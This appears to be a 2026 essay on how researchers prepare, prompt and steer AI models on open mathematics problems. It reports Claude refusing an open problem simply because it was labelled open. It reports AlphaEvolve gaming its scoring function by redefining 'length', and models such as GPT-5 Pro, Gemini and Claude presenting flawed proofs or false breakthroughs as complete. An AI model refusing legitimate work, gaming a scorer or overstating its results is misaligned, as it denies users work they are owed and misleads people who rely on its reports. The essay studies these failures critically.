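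Kit Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, puts much more weight on the model. He expects people to look back on the proof as the moment they realised AI had overtaken humans in perhaps the hardest kind of thinking. He compares it to Move 37, which Google DeepMind's AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and which commentators at first took for a mistake. Singal (2026), in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman*, notes that Alpöge himself gave more of the credit to Claude.

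The comparison with AlphaGo fits the chain of √X lifts, a step that astonished an expert and turned out to work. It fits the proof as a whole less well, because the model had expert suggestions about where to look and AlphaGo did not.

Alpöge almost certainly needed Claude to finish this proof in six weeks, because so much of it lies outside his expertise. That version of Claude probably needed his guidance too, but the evidence for this is weaker, and a later model might not need the guidance.

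His choices led to a proof, but they may also have made it longer than necessary. Alpöge suspects that he built some strange and inefficient decisions into the argument, and he expects much shorter proofs to follow. Five days after the announcement, Rubinstein was checking a version with 76,000 lines of Lean instead of 17 million. Marcus cites a length of 250,000 pages against the proof's elegance, but *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that this number was a joke of Alpöge's and that the real figure was about 60,000.

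### Fluids under a smooth force

In Alpöge's other large project of 2026, neither he nor a model came up with the line of attack. He and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, were studying whether the equations of fluid motion can "blow up", meaning that the speed somewhere in the fluid grows without limit in a finite time. They collaborated privately, without any agreement between their employers.

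If a fluid has velocity u and pressure p, the main Navier–Stokes equation can be written as

f = ∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p − νΔu,

where ν measures the viscosity and f is a force applied from outside. Dropping the last term gives the Euler equation, which describes a fluid without viscosity. The formula also suggests a way to cheat. One can invent a motion that blows up and then calculate the force needed to produce it. Usually the force blows up as well, so the example says nothing about the fluid. The task becomes hard when the force has to stay smooth, because the enormous terms on the right must then cancel almost exactly.

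Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years constructing blow-ups of this kind, but the forces in their constructions were still rough. Buckmaster and Alpöge set out to make them smooth. Buckmaster credits Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa with the basic idea of the programme, says a language model did not propose it, and thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal for this work.

For most of a year the project moved slowly. Buckmaster and Alpöge worked through the literature and improved on preliminary results, using Claude and OpenAI's coding agent Codex. They eventually obtained a blow-up with a smooth force for the porous media equation, which describes fluid seeping through a material such as sand. Then, on 15 August, they obtained the same kind of result for the three-dimensional Euler equations and for the Boussinesq equations, which include buoyancy. They verified the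 proof in Lean a week later. They also believed they had a blow-up for a version of Navier–Stokes with weakened viscosity, but held it back because the Lean check had not finished.

Buckmaster thinks the important thing is that a mathematician and a model can now do all this work in a month. That is remarkable, but two other people had already spent years finding the approach, and he and Alpöge had spent most of a year on preparatory work. A newcomer with the same model and no knowledge of the programme might have spent the month looking for somewhere to start.

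The slow months also suggest that a good line of attack is not enough. Buckmaster and Alpöge had one from the beginning, and both are accomplished mathematicians. Buckmaster does not explain why the results came so suddenly in August. Better models and the preliminary results the two mathematicians had built up are both plausible reasons.

### What "very little human input" left out

The Navier–Stokes problem, which the Clay Mathematics Institute named a Millennium Prize problem in 2000, can be solved in any of four ways. Options A and B require a proof that fluid motion always stays smooth without an external force, either in unlimited space or in a repeating pattern. Options C and D require an example in which smoothness breaks down in the same two settings, and they allow a smooth external force. Buckmaster and Alpöge had quietly chosen to look for a breakdown, which gave them the extra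 freedom of choosing the force.

On 8 September OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a proof of C and D. Buckmaster says that OpenAI at first told him the model had received only the problem statement, and had told Alpöge that "very little human input" was involved. He found this hard to believe because almost nobody else he knew of was taking the forced route, and he did not think a model would arrive at it within a few days from the statement alone.

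Buckmaster says he learned in the same conversation that an entire team had been working on the problem and had tried several things. The team had started with the unforced version and had given the model easier problems first, including Euler. Someone had even asked Codex to write the prompt that OpenAI showed him. He called the computing power "insane".

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's own account. On 1 September its researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems. They also had a new model, still in training, that was doing far better on their tests than earlier ones. So they set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. For Navier–Stokes, some groups received options A and B and others received C and D. On this account, nobody had to predict that the forced route would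 work.

The researchers also gave the agents easier problems. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours on the Euler equations and found a blow-up that needs no outside force, which surprised the researchers. They decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target, moved agents over from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then had Codex collect the most useful insights from each group for use in later prompts. The group that found the proof received these prompts and had about 10,000 agents running at once. It finished 88 hours after the first agents started.

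OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). A rough calculation in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) is consistent with this. The agents produced about 300 billion tokens (words and parts of words) across all the problems, which would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The Navier–Stokes work accounted for about 130 billion of these, or $6.5 million, though nobody outside OpenAI knows what the internal model costs to run.

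The two accounts agree on most of the facts but differ mainly over what should count as human input. Handing out all four options adds no mathematics, because the official problem already lists them. Trying Euler first is guidance, although any specialist would have suggested it. The later prompts drew on the agents' own results, so the ideas in them came from the model, but people decided to pool those ideas and to pursue Navier–Stokes after the Euler success. "Very little human input" may therefore be a fair description of where the ideas in the proof came from, but it describes the whole project poorly, because people made several choices that the head of a research group would normally make. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes the project better, calling the agents autonomous but "under their direction".

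The rumour, though wrong, also helped persuade OpenAI, which had a powerful new model, that these problems were worth an expensive attempt. OpenAI later realised that the rumour concerned Alpöge and Buckmaster, who at that point had solved a forced Euler problem but no Millennium problem. Willison wonders whether merely knowing that an unpublished solution exists might now be enough to set off millions of dollars of spending to get there first.

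Human ideas could also have reached the model through its training. Buckmaster and Alpöge had been putting all their drafts into Codex, and one of them asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on those sessions. He says he got no answer, but stresses that he is not accusing anyone and had not seen the proof. OpenAI states that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, and that it accessed no specific user data to solve the problem. It thinks it unlikely that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but cannot rule this out. It adds that the proofs differ significantly, and that even the Euler results differ because its own needs no force. Howlett, in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, reports that the company denied all the allegations about the proof's origins. The different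 Euler results make simple copying unlikely. They are weaker evidence on whether the drafts made the model generally better at this kind of problem, which would be very hard to detect.

OpenAI's approach shows how computing power can partly replace choosing which side of a question to try to prove. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge said they had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down without any outside force. Pagel explains that this would be a stronger result than OpenAI's. If they are right, the agents assigned to prove that unforced motion always stays smooth were trying to prove a false statement. A mathematician who made the same choice could have lost years, whereas OpenAI would have lost only part of a few days' computing. But the Clay Institute had already written out the four options. Nobody had a comparable list of analogies that might lead to the Riemann hypothesis,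 so Alpöge had to find an analogy.

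## Stating the question and preparing the model

After choosing a problem and an approach, a person still has to write a prompt. It can be a single sentence, or it can include definitions, a related paper, a draft proof, an easier case or a list of steps. OpenAI's agents, for instance, had a solution of the Euler equations to work from when they found the Navier–Stokes proof. Such material takes time to prepare, and it is often hard to tell afterwards whether it made a difference.

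### What to add to the question

Definitions are the easiest addition to a prompt. When the physicist Robert Scherrer of Vanderbilt University asked GPT-5 Pro to evaluate an integral over a sphere, he specified which angles he meant by θ and φ, because physicists and mathematicians use them the opposite way round. He also left out some factors of (−1)ⁿ, since he wanted the answer only for odd n. The model pointed out that the integral, as written, does not converge when n is even.

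A related paper gives the model results and notation it may not have learned, especially if the paper came out after the model was trained. A draft proof shows how far the current argument gets and which step is weak. An easier case can supply a pattern to follow, and dividing the problem gives the person parts small enough to check.

These additions can also do harm. A supplied paper may lead the model to persist with a poor method, and the model may repeat an error from a supplied draft. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026), which tests models on randomly chosen conjectures, guards against this with prompts that include mathematical context and an earlier attempt, but instruct the model to treat the attempt as untrusted notes and verify its claims before using them. The prompts also tell the model not to stop just because people have labelled the problem open.

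### A warm-up question about black holes

The best-known example of preparing a model with an easier case comes from Alex Lupsasca, a physicist at Vanderbilt and OpenAI. He tested GPT-5 Pro on a problem he had recently solved himself. It concerns fields around a rotating black hole of mass M, where a is its angular momentum divided by M. If a simple field ψ does not change with time and is symmetric about the axis of rotation, it obeys the equation

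∂/∂r [Δ ∂ψ/∂r] + ∂/∂x [(1 − x²) ∂ψ/∂x] = 0, with Δ = r² − 2Mr + a².

Here r measures distance from the black hole and x is the cosine of the angle from the axis. Lupsasca asked for the symmetries of this equation, meaning the continuous transformations that turn any solution into another solution. These symmetries help explain why, in general relativity, a steady tidal pull does not deform a black hole.

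GPT-5 Pro reasoned for 5 minutes and 13 seconds and answered that there were none, apart from trivial rescalings. This was wrong. Lupsasca opened a new session and started with the case in which M and a are both zero, so that there is no black hole at all. In terms of the distance ρ from the axis and the height z along it, the equation becomes

∂²ψ/∂ρ² + ∂²ψ/∂z² + (1/ρ) ∂ψ/∂ρ = 0.

The model found all the symmetries of this equation in 10 minutes and 27 seconds. Lupsasca then repeated his original question word for word in the same session, and after another 18 minutes and 9 seconds the model gave the right answer, according to Bubeck and colleagues.

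The easier case is so useful because the two equations are really the same. Lupsasca (2025), in *Why there is no Love in black holes*, shows that the substitution

ρ = √((1 − x²)Δ), z = (r − M)x

turns the second equation exactly into the first. A simple solution shows this at work. The function ψ = z solves the flat equation, because all the derivatives in it are zero. The substitution turns this function into ψ = (r − M)x. In the black-hole equation, the first term is then 2(r − M)x and the second is −2(r − M)x, so they cancel as they should.

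The symmetries carry over in the same way. Nothing in the flat equation depends on z itself, so anyone can see that sliding a solution up or down the axis gives another solution. Mathematicians write this symmetry as ∂/∂z. In the black-hole variables it becomes

[xΔ ∂/∂r + (r − M)(1 − x²) ∂/∂x] / [(r − M)² − (M² − a²)x²],

which hardly anyone would guess. A second symmetry stretches ρ and z by the same factor, and a third combines a shift with an inversion. Both look just as forbidding near a black hole.

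Lupsasca did not give the model the substitution. He suggests that the model may have found a similar one, or may have recognised the pattern in the flat case and looked for a counterpart. The warm-up question could also have helped simply by putting three symmetries of a closely related equation in the model's context, which perhaps made it less likely to conclude that there were none.

Removing the black hole is an obvious simplification for a physicist to try, but Lupsasca already knew the answer. He had found the symmetries through a long computer-assisted calculation, which he calls very tedious, and only in retrospect saw that the flat equation gives them much more easily. A researcher who did not know this might have started with, for example, a non-rotating black hole, and nobody has reported whether that would have worked.

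The warm-up question may also have made no difference, since a model can give different answers to the same question. If GPT-5 Pro solved this problem half the time without any preparation, a failure followed by a success would happen in one out of four pairs of attempts. The successful attempt also lasted more than three times as long as the failed one. The warm-up question may have caused the longer reasoning, or the model may simply have needed more time. Lupsasca reports one attempt of each kind, and only repeated trials could separate these explanations, ideally including some with an unrelated warm-up of similar length. Bubeck and colleagues warn that results may depend on fine details of the prompts and can be hard to reproduce.

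### Starting from an existing paper

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI gave GPT-5 Pro a whole paper and asked it to improve the main theorem. The paper was about gradient descent, the standard way to find the lowest point of a function f by repeatedly stepping downhill:

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ − η∇f(xₙ).

The number η sets the size of the steps, and a constant L limits how quickly the slope of f can change. For convex functions, which are bowl-shaped, the method converges when η is below 2/L. The paper studied when each step is guaranteed to lower f by no more than the step before, which was a new question. Its first version proved that this guarantee holds for η up to 1/L and showed that it can fail above 1.75/L. A second version closed the gap by proving that the guarantee holds up to 1.75/L.

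Bubeck supplied only the first version. After about 17 minutes the model returned a correct proof for η up to 1.5/L. If Dₙ is the amount by which step n lowers f, and G is the change in the gradient during that step, the proof shows that

Dₙ − Dₙ₊₁ ≥ (1/L + 1/(2L) − η)|G|².

The right-hand side cannot be negative if η is at most 3/(2L). Bubeck estimated that some experts could have found this in hours and that most would have needed a few days. This was the first paper he tried, so the result is not the best of many attempts.

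He also read through the model's reasoning to make sure it had not searched the web, where it could have found the second version. This was a sensible precaution. Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *OpenFrontiers*, tested seven AI agents on 40 recently solved research problems. Without outside material, each agent solved between zero and seven. With web access, the best agent solved 27, but nearly always by fetching the published solution. Anyone who supplies a model with papers on a problem should first check that the answer isn't in one of them.

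GPT-5 Pro's proof is a tidier variant of the argument in the first version, whereas the proof that reaches 1.75/L weights several inequalities so that certain terms cancel. The supplied paper may have helped the model get started but also kept it on an approach that falls short of the best answer. Bubeck does not report asking GPT-5 Pro the question without the paper, which might have settled this. He does report that internal OpenAI models derived 1.75/L from the question alone, which suggests that stronger models need less preparation. But those models could think for a few hours, so time may have mattered as much as strength, and he does not say how many attempts they made.

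### Scherrer's integral

Scherrer's integral came from a problem about cosmic strings, hypothetical thin defects left over from the early universe. He wanted to know how strongly a loop of string emits gravitational waves at each multiple n of its basic frequency. After about six months he had solved the simplest case, a square loop, but his method worked only for even n. His numerical results suggested that the answer for large odd n was almost certainly the same.

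GPT-5 Pro ran for several hours on the odd case without producing anything, and Scherrer stopped it. He repeated the prompt with one addition, a sentence that mentioned his published solution for even n. This time the model answered in 40 minutes. For large odd n it gave the integral as

4π[ln(nπ) + γ − Ci(nπ)],

where γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. The last term fades as n grows, which leaves exactly the formula Scherrer had found for even n. He had not known about that last term, which matters when n is small.

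The added sentence may not explain the model's success, because the model did not use the method in Scherrer's paper. Scherrer had cut the integral into three pieces and treated each separately. The model expanded it in Legendre polynomials and then in Bessel functions, an approach he had suspected might exist but had never found. The reference could still have helped by showing that the problem had a solution of a certain form. Or the second run may have gone better by chance. The first might also have succeeded if Scherrer had waited longer.

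### A statistics paper with two loose bounds

*Solving a Research Problem in Mathematical Statistics with AI Assistance* (Dobriban, 2025) gives the clearest example of a draft being useful. Edgar Dobriban, a statistician at the University of Pennsylvania, wanted to know how accurately the best method can estimate the original distribution at a given point when all the data points have been shifted slightly, by about ε on average.

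He and a co-author had proved upper and lower bounds on the unavoidable error, but the two were far apart. For one-dimensional data with a modest amount of smoothness, and enough data that only the shifts matter, the bounds put the squared error between ε^(4/3) and ε^(2/3), ignoring constant factors. They did not know which bound to improve. The correct answer in this case turned out to be ε^(4/5), so both bounds had to be improved.

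Dobriban pasted the theorem and its proof into GPT-5 Pro and added short requests, such as one for a better upper bound. When he asked the model to improve the bounds until they matched, it identified one lemma as the problem. The lemma estimated the cost of adding a small bump to a distribution as proportional to the bump's height, but the true cost is proportional to the square of the height, which is much less for small bumps. The model proposed a replacement that used the Benamou–Brenier formulation, which treats the change from one distribution to another as the flow of a fluid. Dobriban was not familiar with this technique.

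The model could not have criticised that lemma if it had seen only the theorem, so the draft clearly affected what it did. It might still have found the right bound without the draft.

A later step is better evidence that human input mattered. The upper bound required the density to stay bounded as one distribution changed into the other. Dobriban asked several times for a proof or a suitable reference, and the model failed to provide either. He then sketched a proof based on a similar argument in geometry, and the model completed it. Lupsasca's model failed once before he helped it, but this model had failed several times on the same question. Dobriban's sketch was also guidance in the full sense, since it contained the main idea of the proof.

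The whole project took a few weeks and hundreds of queries, many of them to correct mistakes. Dobriban estimates that it might otherwise have taken several months.

### What the guides recommend

Two guides try to draw general advice from such experiences. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, 2026) collects case studies, mostly from theoretical computer science. It suggests first asking the model to work through a relevant paper, partly to see how well it understands the subject, and then giving it small lemmas or calculations. Someone who already has a proof strategy can supply it as a "scaffold" and leave the details to the model, as Dobriban did with his sketch.

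Some of their advice involves no mathematical input. To check a difficult proof, they tell the model to write a review, search that review for hallucinated errors, and then revise it. This procedure uncovered a fatal flaw in a cryptography preprint. The paper's definition required perfect consistency, but its construction achieved only statistical consistency, which is weaker. For a problem about cosmic strings, the researchers prepared by building a reliable test. Their system checked each proposed formula numerically and returned any code errors to the model.

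Lisa Carbone, a mathematician at Rutgers University, gives more basic instructions. One of her examples asks for the arithmetic progression that corresponds to prime numbers of the form 4n + 1 ending in 3, such as 13, 53 and 73. Her prompt first states that those ending in 1, such as 41, 61 and 101, correspond to 20k + 1, which makes the answer, 20k + 13, easy to find. This resembles Lupsasca's warm-up question, except that Carbone supplies the solved example instead of having the model solve it.

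Carbone (2025), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with Generative AI*, also recommends uploading all the necessary background and keeping work on a hard problem in a single chat. She advises readers to restrict the methods the model may use, break up difficult tasks, and never ask for a complex proof all at once.

OpenAI's single-prompt results of October 2026 show that the last rule is outdated. Carbone had already noted that reasoning models divide problems into steps internally, and that short prompts with a clear goal may suit them better. Her advice to supply the right background has probably held up better than her advice on how to make a model reason.

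Neither guide compares its methods with asking a plain question. The Gemini collection reports what researchers did when they succeeded, and most of its cases used an internal version of the model that Google had given a curated set of solutions to mathematics problems. Some of the preparation therefore happened before any researcher wrote a prompt, and readers who follow the same steps with an ordinary model may benefit less.

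### Finding out what to ask

In the cases so far, the person already knew what the question was. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) studied mathematicians who often had to discover the question as they worked. The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, gave 11 outside mathematicians access to AlphaEvolve, the company's program-writing system, for three months. The participants were faculty members and senior researchers at universities in the United States and Europe, and some of them rarely wrote code. They ran more than 2,300 experiments on problems they chose, and one result was the project that found cubes hidden among permutations. The researchers interviewed the participants and analysed the interviews, chat messages and records of the experiments.

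A user of AlphaEvolve must provide a description of the problem, a simple starting program and a function that scores each new program. An assistant built on a language model drafts all three from a short description. Most participants wrote only a brief first description and expected to correct the assistant's drafts. They usually began with short runs and changed the set-up several times before starting a run that would last days. The researchers call this process "intentmaking" because the participants were working out what they wanted while they used the system.

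Writing the scoring function was often the hardest part. One participant wanted to cover every case with as few hyperplanes (flat slices through a many-dimensional space) as possible. The score counted only whole hyperplanes, so it didn't show whether a failed attempt was close to success. The participant asked about partial scores, but worried that covering 99% of the cases was a very different problem from covering all of them. A member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested allowing incomplete solutions with a heavy penalty for everything they missed. This let the search progress gradually while keeping full coverage as the goal.

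A poor scoring function can also reward nonsense. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve defined a new kind of list and changed what "length" meant for it, which raised the score without solving the problem. Participants had to find and close such loopholes one at a time, and in doing so they learned about both their mathematical problem and AlphaEvolve's behaviour.

Experienced users had also found that a less obvious question sometimes worked better. One example involved the kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. AlphaEvolve did better when they asked for a program that improves an arrangement of spheres within a time limit than when they asked for the arrangement directly. Choosing the better question is a human contribution, although it draws more on knowledge of the system than of the mathematics.

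The study describes this work well, but it has no comparison group, so it does not measure how much the work improved the results. The participants could get advice from the people who built AlphaEvolve, and they did not have to worry about the cost of failed experiments. Someone with a limited budget would have to be more careful with the first version. AlphaEvolve also needs an explicit score, whereas a person can ask a chat model to prove a theorem without inventing a score.

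### Controlled tests of hints

In 2026, several groups compared prompts with and without extra help. They mostly used tasks with known answers because they had hundreds of runs to score. The results therefore apply only indirectly to open problems.

Supplying a textbook made little difference in *AutoformBench* (2026), which covers 341 tasks in advanced mathematics written in Lean. Claude Opus 5 solved 204 with the relevant textbook and 200 without it, while Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 136 and 133. Both models consulted the book in more than 93% of the runs with access to it. In some runs, the way the book divided up a proof helped, but in others the models found shorter arguments without it. The textbook probably added little because the models already knew this mathematics, whereas they would not know the contents of an unpublished manuscript such as Dobriban's.

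Help also seems to matter more on harder problems. *ProsaBuddy* (2026) tests a system that proves lemmas about whether computer programs will meet their deadlines. Without the human-written proofs in the accompanying paper, the system still proved the simpler lemmas but did significantly worse on the difficult ones.

The same hint can help one model and hurt another. In *MathAdv* (2026), hints in ordinary language helped two general-purpose models write Lean proofs but hindered two models specialised for such proofs. *Improving semantic equivalence in research-level math formalization* (2026) also found that hints made a specialised prover perform worse, perhaps because the extra prose distracted it.

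Wording alone can have a large effect. *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (Zeevi, Jensen and Strome, 2026) tested models on 48 invented puzzles about 12 laboratories. The models had to work out which laboratories had accidentally swapped increases and decreases throughout their records. Given the puzzles as equations, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 90% and Claude Opus 5 solved 96%.

They then rewrote the same puzzles as laboratory reports in which a wrong answer looked more biologically plausible. Even when the prompt told Claude to look for a formal representation, it solved only 44%. Adding a sentence explaining that two laboratories had independently performed each experiment raised this to 92%, though the sentence did not reveal which reports belonged together. The added sentence did not help GPT-5.6 Sol, which went from 88% to 85%, a difference that could easily be chance.

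*H²R* (2026), which uses problems in three linked parts, comes closest to testing warm-up questions. Giving eight models the correct answer to the first part raised their accuracy on the third by an average of 5.5%. Giving them the answer to the second part, which leads directly to the third, raised it by 8%. Solutions to both parts helped more than the correct answer to either one, even when those solutions contained mistakes. This supports Lupsasca's idea of solving a related problem first and suggests choosing one as close as possible to the real question.

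Thinking time can have an even larger effect. In *SciResearch-Eval*, Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora (2026) had models measure the thermal properties of a simulated plate with software that sometimes left out important physics. Models reported a range for each property, and the score penalised both vague ranges and confident mistakes. Advice to widen the ranges had no effect. Telling the model to look for conditions in which the software was accurate, and to rely on measurements made there, improved Claude Opus 5.5's score by a factor of 2.5. A second, preregistered test on new tasks gave a similar result.

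The hint helped most when the model could follow it by changing one thing, such as heating the plate more gently. It did not help when the plate contained a hidden glued joint and the model had to reason about where to place the thermometers.

Weston and colleagues also ran Opus 5.5 without any hint but at a higher reasoning setting. Its score improved by a factor of 28, and it wrote about 13 times as much text. Several older or smaller models gained nothing from more reasoning. But Opus 5.5's improvement makes it harder to attribute GPT-5 Pro's success with the black-hole equation entirely to the warm-up question. A fair comparison would need to give GPT-5 Pro about 29 minutes on the original question alone, the time it spent on the warm-up and the second attempt combined.

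## Steering and correcting a long exchange

A model's first answer to a hard problem is often wrong or incomplete, even when someone has prepared the model carefully. The person then has to decide whether to ask the model to fix the answer, try another direction or start again. These decisions are easiest to follow in projects that published parts of the conversation, including failed attempts.

### Does AdaBoost always cycle?

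Wang (2026), in *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs*, gives an unusually full account. Erik Wang of Stanford University answered an open question about AdaBoost, a method that combines many crude rules for classifying data into an accurate one. AdaBoost gives each training example a weight. In each round it picks the rule that does best on the weighted examples, then shifts weight towards the examples which that rule gets wrong. Let r be the total weight of the examples the rule gets right minus the total weight of those it gets wrong. An example with weight D then gets the new weight

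D/(1 + r) if the rule was right about it, or D/(1 − r) if the rule was wrong.

In small cases the weights settle into a repeating cycle. In 2012 Cynthia Rudin, Robert Schapire and Ingrid Daubechies asked whether they always do, and Wang's counterexample shows that they don't.

It joins two small AdaBoost problems, A and B. Each example in the combined problem is a pair, with one half from A and one from B, and each rule looks at only one half. In each round AdaBoost updates whichever problem has the better rule and leaves the other unchanged. After a while the updates come in bursts of five to the same problem. Each burst brings that problem closer to a cycle, multiplying its remaining distance by about 0.307 for A and 0.452 for B. The next burst goes to whichever problem is further away, so the two distances shrink together. After a bursts for A and b for B, 0.307ᵃ and 0.452ᵇ therefore stay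 within a fixed factor of each other, and A's share of the bursts approaches about 0.4026.

This share is irrational. If the winners eventually followed a repeating pattern, A's share would be a fraction such as 2/5, so no such pattern exists and the weights never settle into a cycle. Wang proves the irrationality with the algebraic norm. The norm of a product is the product of the norms, and the norm is ½ for A's factor and 1 for B's. If the share were rational, some power of A's factor would equal some power of B's, which is impossible because no positive power of ½ equals 1.

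### Two weeks and 133 prompts

Wang took the question from SolveAll, Edgar Dobriban's collection of open research problems, and gave it to GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini Deep Think in a single prompt. Claude regularly declined because it recognised the problem as open, and Wang had the same difficulty with the other models. Gemini often claimed solutions with flaws that all three models could find immediately. GPT-5.4 Pro made the most sophisticated attempts, but telling it to "keep pushing" helped little. Wang had more success against refusals when he restated the task and named a direction to try.

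After about ten failed attempts, he divided the work. GPT-5.4 Pro tried to solve the problem, and Claude read the accumulated attempts in a new conversation each time, summarised them and suggested what to do next. When GPT-5.4 Pro had worked out every case with four rules, Claude called this "strategically a dead end" because the number of cases grows without limit. But Claude's own suggestions were all ways of proving that AdaBoost always cycles.

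The breakthrough began when GPT-5.4 Pro reported that it had no full solution but showed that AdaBoost can split into two competing problems, and that a pair with an irrational ratio between their rates would disprove the conjecture. Claude's next summary presented a choice between finding such a pair and proving that the ratio is always rational, and judged the rationality claim probably false. GPT-5.4 Pro still spent its next few attempts on the proof. Wang then told it explicitly to pursue the disproof, and after several more failed attempts it produced the counterexample.

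His instruction contained almost no mathematics. The models had already written down both options, and Claude had rated one as more promising, but GPT-5.4 Pro had not acted on this. Wang concludes that GPT-5.4 Pro could try many approaches to a problem as long as they led to the same conclusion, but struggled to switch from a proof to a disproof. A system that assigned some agents to each option, as OpenAI did for the Navier–Stokes problem, might have found the counterexample without him.

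Wang also found that GPT-5.4 Pro tended to stick with an approach in a long conversation, whereas Claude, which started afresh each time, readily recommended changes. This is a good reason to try a new conversation when an old one is stuck, but only weak evidence that starting afresh caused the difference, because the models also differed.

The choice of direction mattered partly because each answer took so long. GPT-5.4 Pro took 29 minutes on average to respond, and up to about two hours. Wang's saved conversations contain 133 prompts and 64 hours of the model's working time. Exploration and failed attempts took only 19 of those hours. Building and refining the counterexample took 33, much of it spent turning the first candidate into a statement precise enough for a computer to check, and verification took the rest. The construction appeared after roughly two weeks, but Wang needed more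 than a month after that to check it.

Follow-up conversations with two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, then made the result much simpler, reducing the number of training examples it needed from 10³⁰ to 2,500. Those models might also have needed less steering towards the disproof. To find out, someone would have to give them the original question without letting them search for the published answer.

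### Marking whose idea was whose

In *Accelerating mathematical research with language models* (2025), Adil Salim proved a lemma with GPT-5 Pro and coloured the proof line by line, with blue for ideas that came mostly from the model and black for ideas that came mostly from him.

The lemma begins with a convex, or bowl-shaped, function φ. Adding a small multiple t of another function h can put dents in the bowl. The convex envelope of φ + th is the highest convex function that never rises above φ + th, which roughly fills in the dents. Salim expected that, for small t, the envelope's slope at a point x would be the slope of φ plus t times the slope of h, with an error much smaller than t.

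GPT-5 Pro correctly showed that near x the function φ + th lies above a parabola that touches it at x. It then concluded that φ + th is strongly convex around x, so there are no dents there to fill in. This does not follow. For example, the function u²(2 + sin(1/u)) lies on or above the parabola u², but it wiggles infinitely often near 0 and is not convex on any interval around 0.

Salim objected, and later asked the model to explain again how the parabola led to its conclusion. This time GPT-5 Pro claimed only that, for small enough t, the function and its envelope are exactly equal at the point x itself. The new claim was correct, but the proof was still wrong. Salim thinks finding this claim was the hardest part of the problem.

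Salim then suggested proving that φ + th lies everywhere above its tangent at x. GPT-5 Pro proved this near x. Its approach for points further away was right, but it kept making mistakes, so Salim finished that part himself. The model then proved the statement about slopes in a single attempt.

The colours show who supplied an idea but not which objection led to it. GPT-5 Pro found the right claim while answering Salim's doubts about a proof it had presented as complete. If he had accepted that proof, nothing would have prompted the model to look for a better claim.

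Percentages are even harder to interpret, because an objection that saves a month and a routine calculation have no common unit. Edward Chang, a computer scientist at Stanford, worked with Claude and GPT on the Collatz conjecture from February to April 2026. The project ran about 1,000 computer scripts and recorded 630 results without proving the conjecture. *Exploring Collatz Dynamics with Human-LLM Collaboration* (Chang, 2026) credits Claude with 37% of the contribution over two days in April, GPT with 30% and Chang with 33%.

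### Directing without the mathematics

Salim could spot the false step because he knew convex analysis. Jaideep Sai Padhi of Purdue University had taken only one university mathematics course, multivariable calculus, when he began working with Claude on problems posed by the combinatorialist Doron Zeilberger and his collaborators. Between June and August 2026 they solved five and made progress on two more. Padhi (2026) says in *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* that Claude supplied the mathematical ideas, the proofs and all the code. Padhi chose the problems, ran the computations, decided when to give up on an approach and looked for errors.

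One of the problems concerns Chomp, a game played on a rectangular chocolate bar. On each turn, a player eats a square together with everything below it and to its right, and whoever eats the poisoned top-left square loses. The first player can win on any bar with more than one square, but usually only one opening move works. Zeilberger had promised a $100 donation for a bar with at least three winning openings. Padhi and Claude found that the 10 × 42 bar has exactly three.

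Padhi describes his role as adversarial. He kept asking which independently known value Claude had checked a result against, what the output would look like if the result were wrong, and how long a computation would take. He also made Claude try every new method on a solved problem first. Another challenge was to compute a coefficient in a five-variable algebraic series called the Geode. Claude's program first had to reproduce the known four-variable coefficient, which it did in under three minutes, whereas the original computation had taken 35.9 hours. The five-variable answer has 8,367 digits.

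Padhi also had to stop Claude from repeating itself on one of the two unsolved problems, where it kept announcing breakthroughs that brought back an earlier obstacle in new notation. He asked it to say what would prove each new approach wrong and to check the approach against a list of those it had already ruled out. A calculation finally ended the cycle by showing that all these approaches led to a system with roughly 70,000 unknowns.

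Padhi's experience suggests that a person can direct a model usefully without being able to invent the mathematics. It helped that these problems offered many known numbers to test against. Such tests are less conclusive for a long proof. Two of the solved conjectures rest on a theorem about random walks, and although agreement with computed values supports the theorem, someone with more training has to read its proof to check that every step is valid.

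He believes Claude working unsupervised would have produced a confident but substantially incorrect document. His list of errors makes this plausible, though it cannot show how many of them Claude would have found if he had told it to test everything and left it alone.

### The kinds of mistake they found

Some errors were invalid steps. GPT-5 Pro repeatedly used the inequality −|y − x| > −r for points y outside a ball of radius r around x, where the opposite is true. Pointing out a mistake did not always prevent it from recurring. Salim asked whether φ must curve upwards by at least some fixed amount throughout a small ball around x. GPT-5 Pro correctly answered no and described a counterexample, but its next answer repeated the claim that φ + th was convex on a whole ball.

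Models also misreported sources. GPT-5 Pro cited a standard textbook for a property of a function's gradient, but the book seemed to establish it only for the function itself. The model conceded this when Salim asked about it. This kind of error is harder to catch than an invented paper, because the book exists and covers the right subject.

An argument can also be valid but start from the wrong definition. Much of the early AdaBoost work used the wrong version of a condition meant to ensure that some rule always does better than chance. Anyone can satisfy the wrong version by adding one example that every rule gets right, so that version excludes nothing. Claude flagged the problem in its summary of the earlier attempts.

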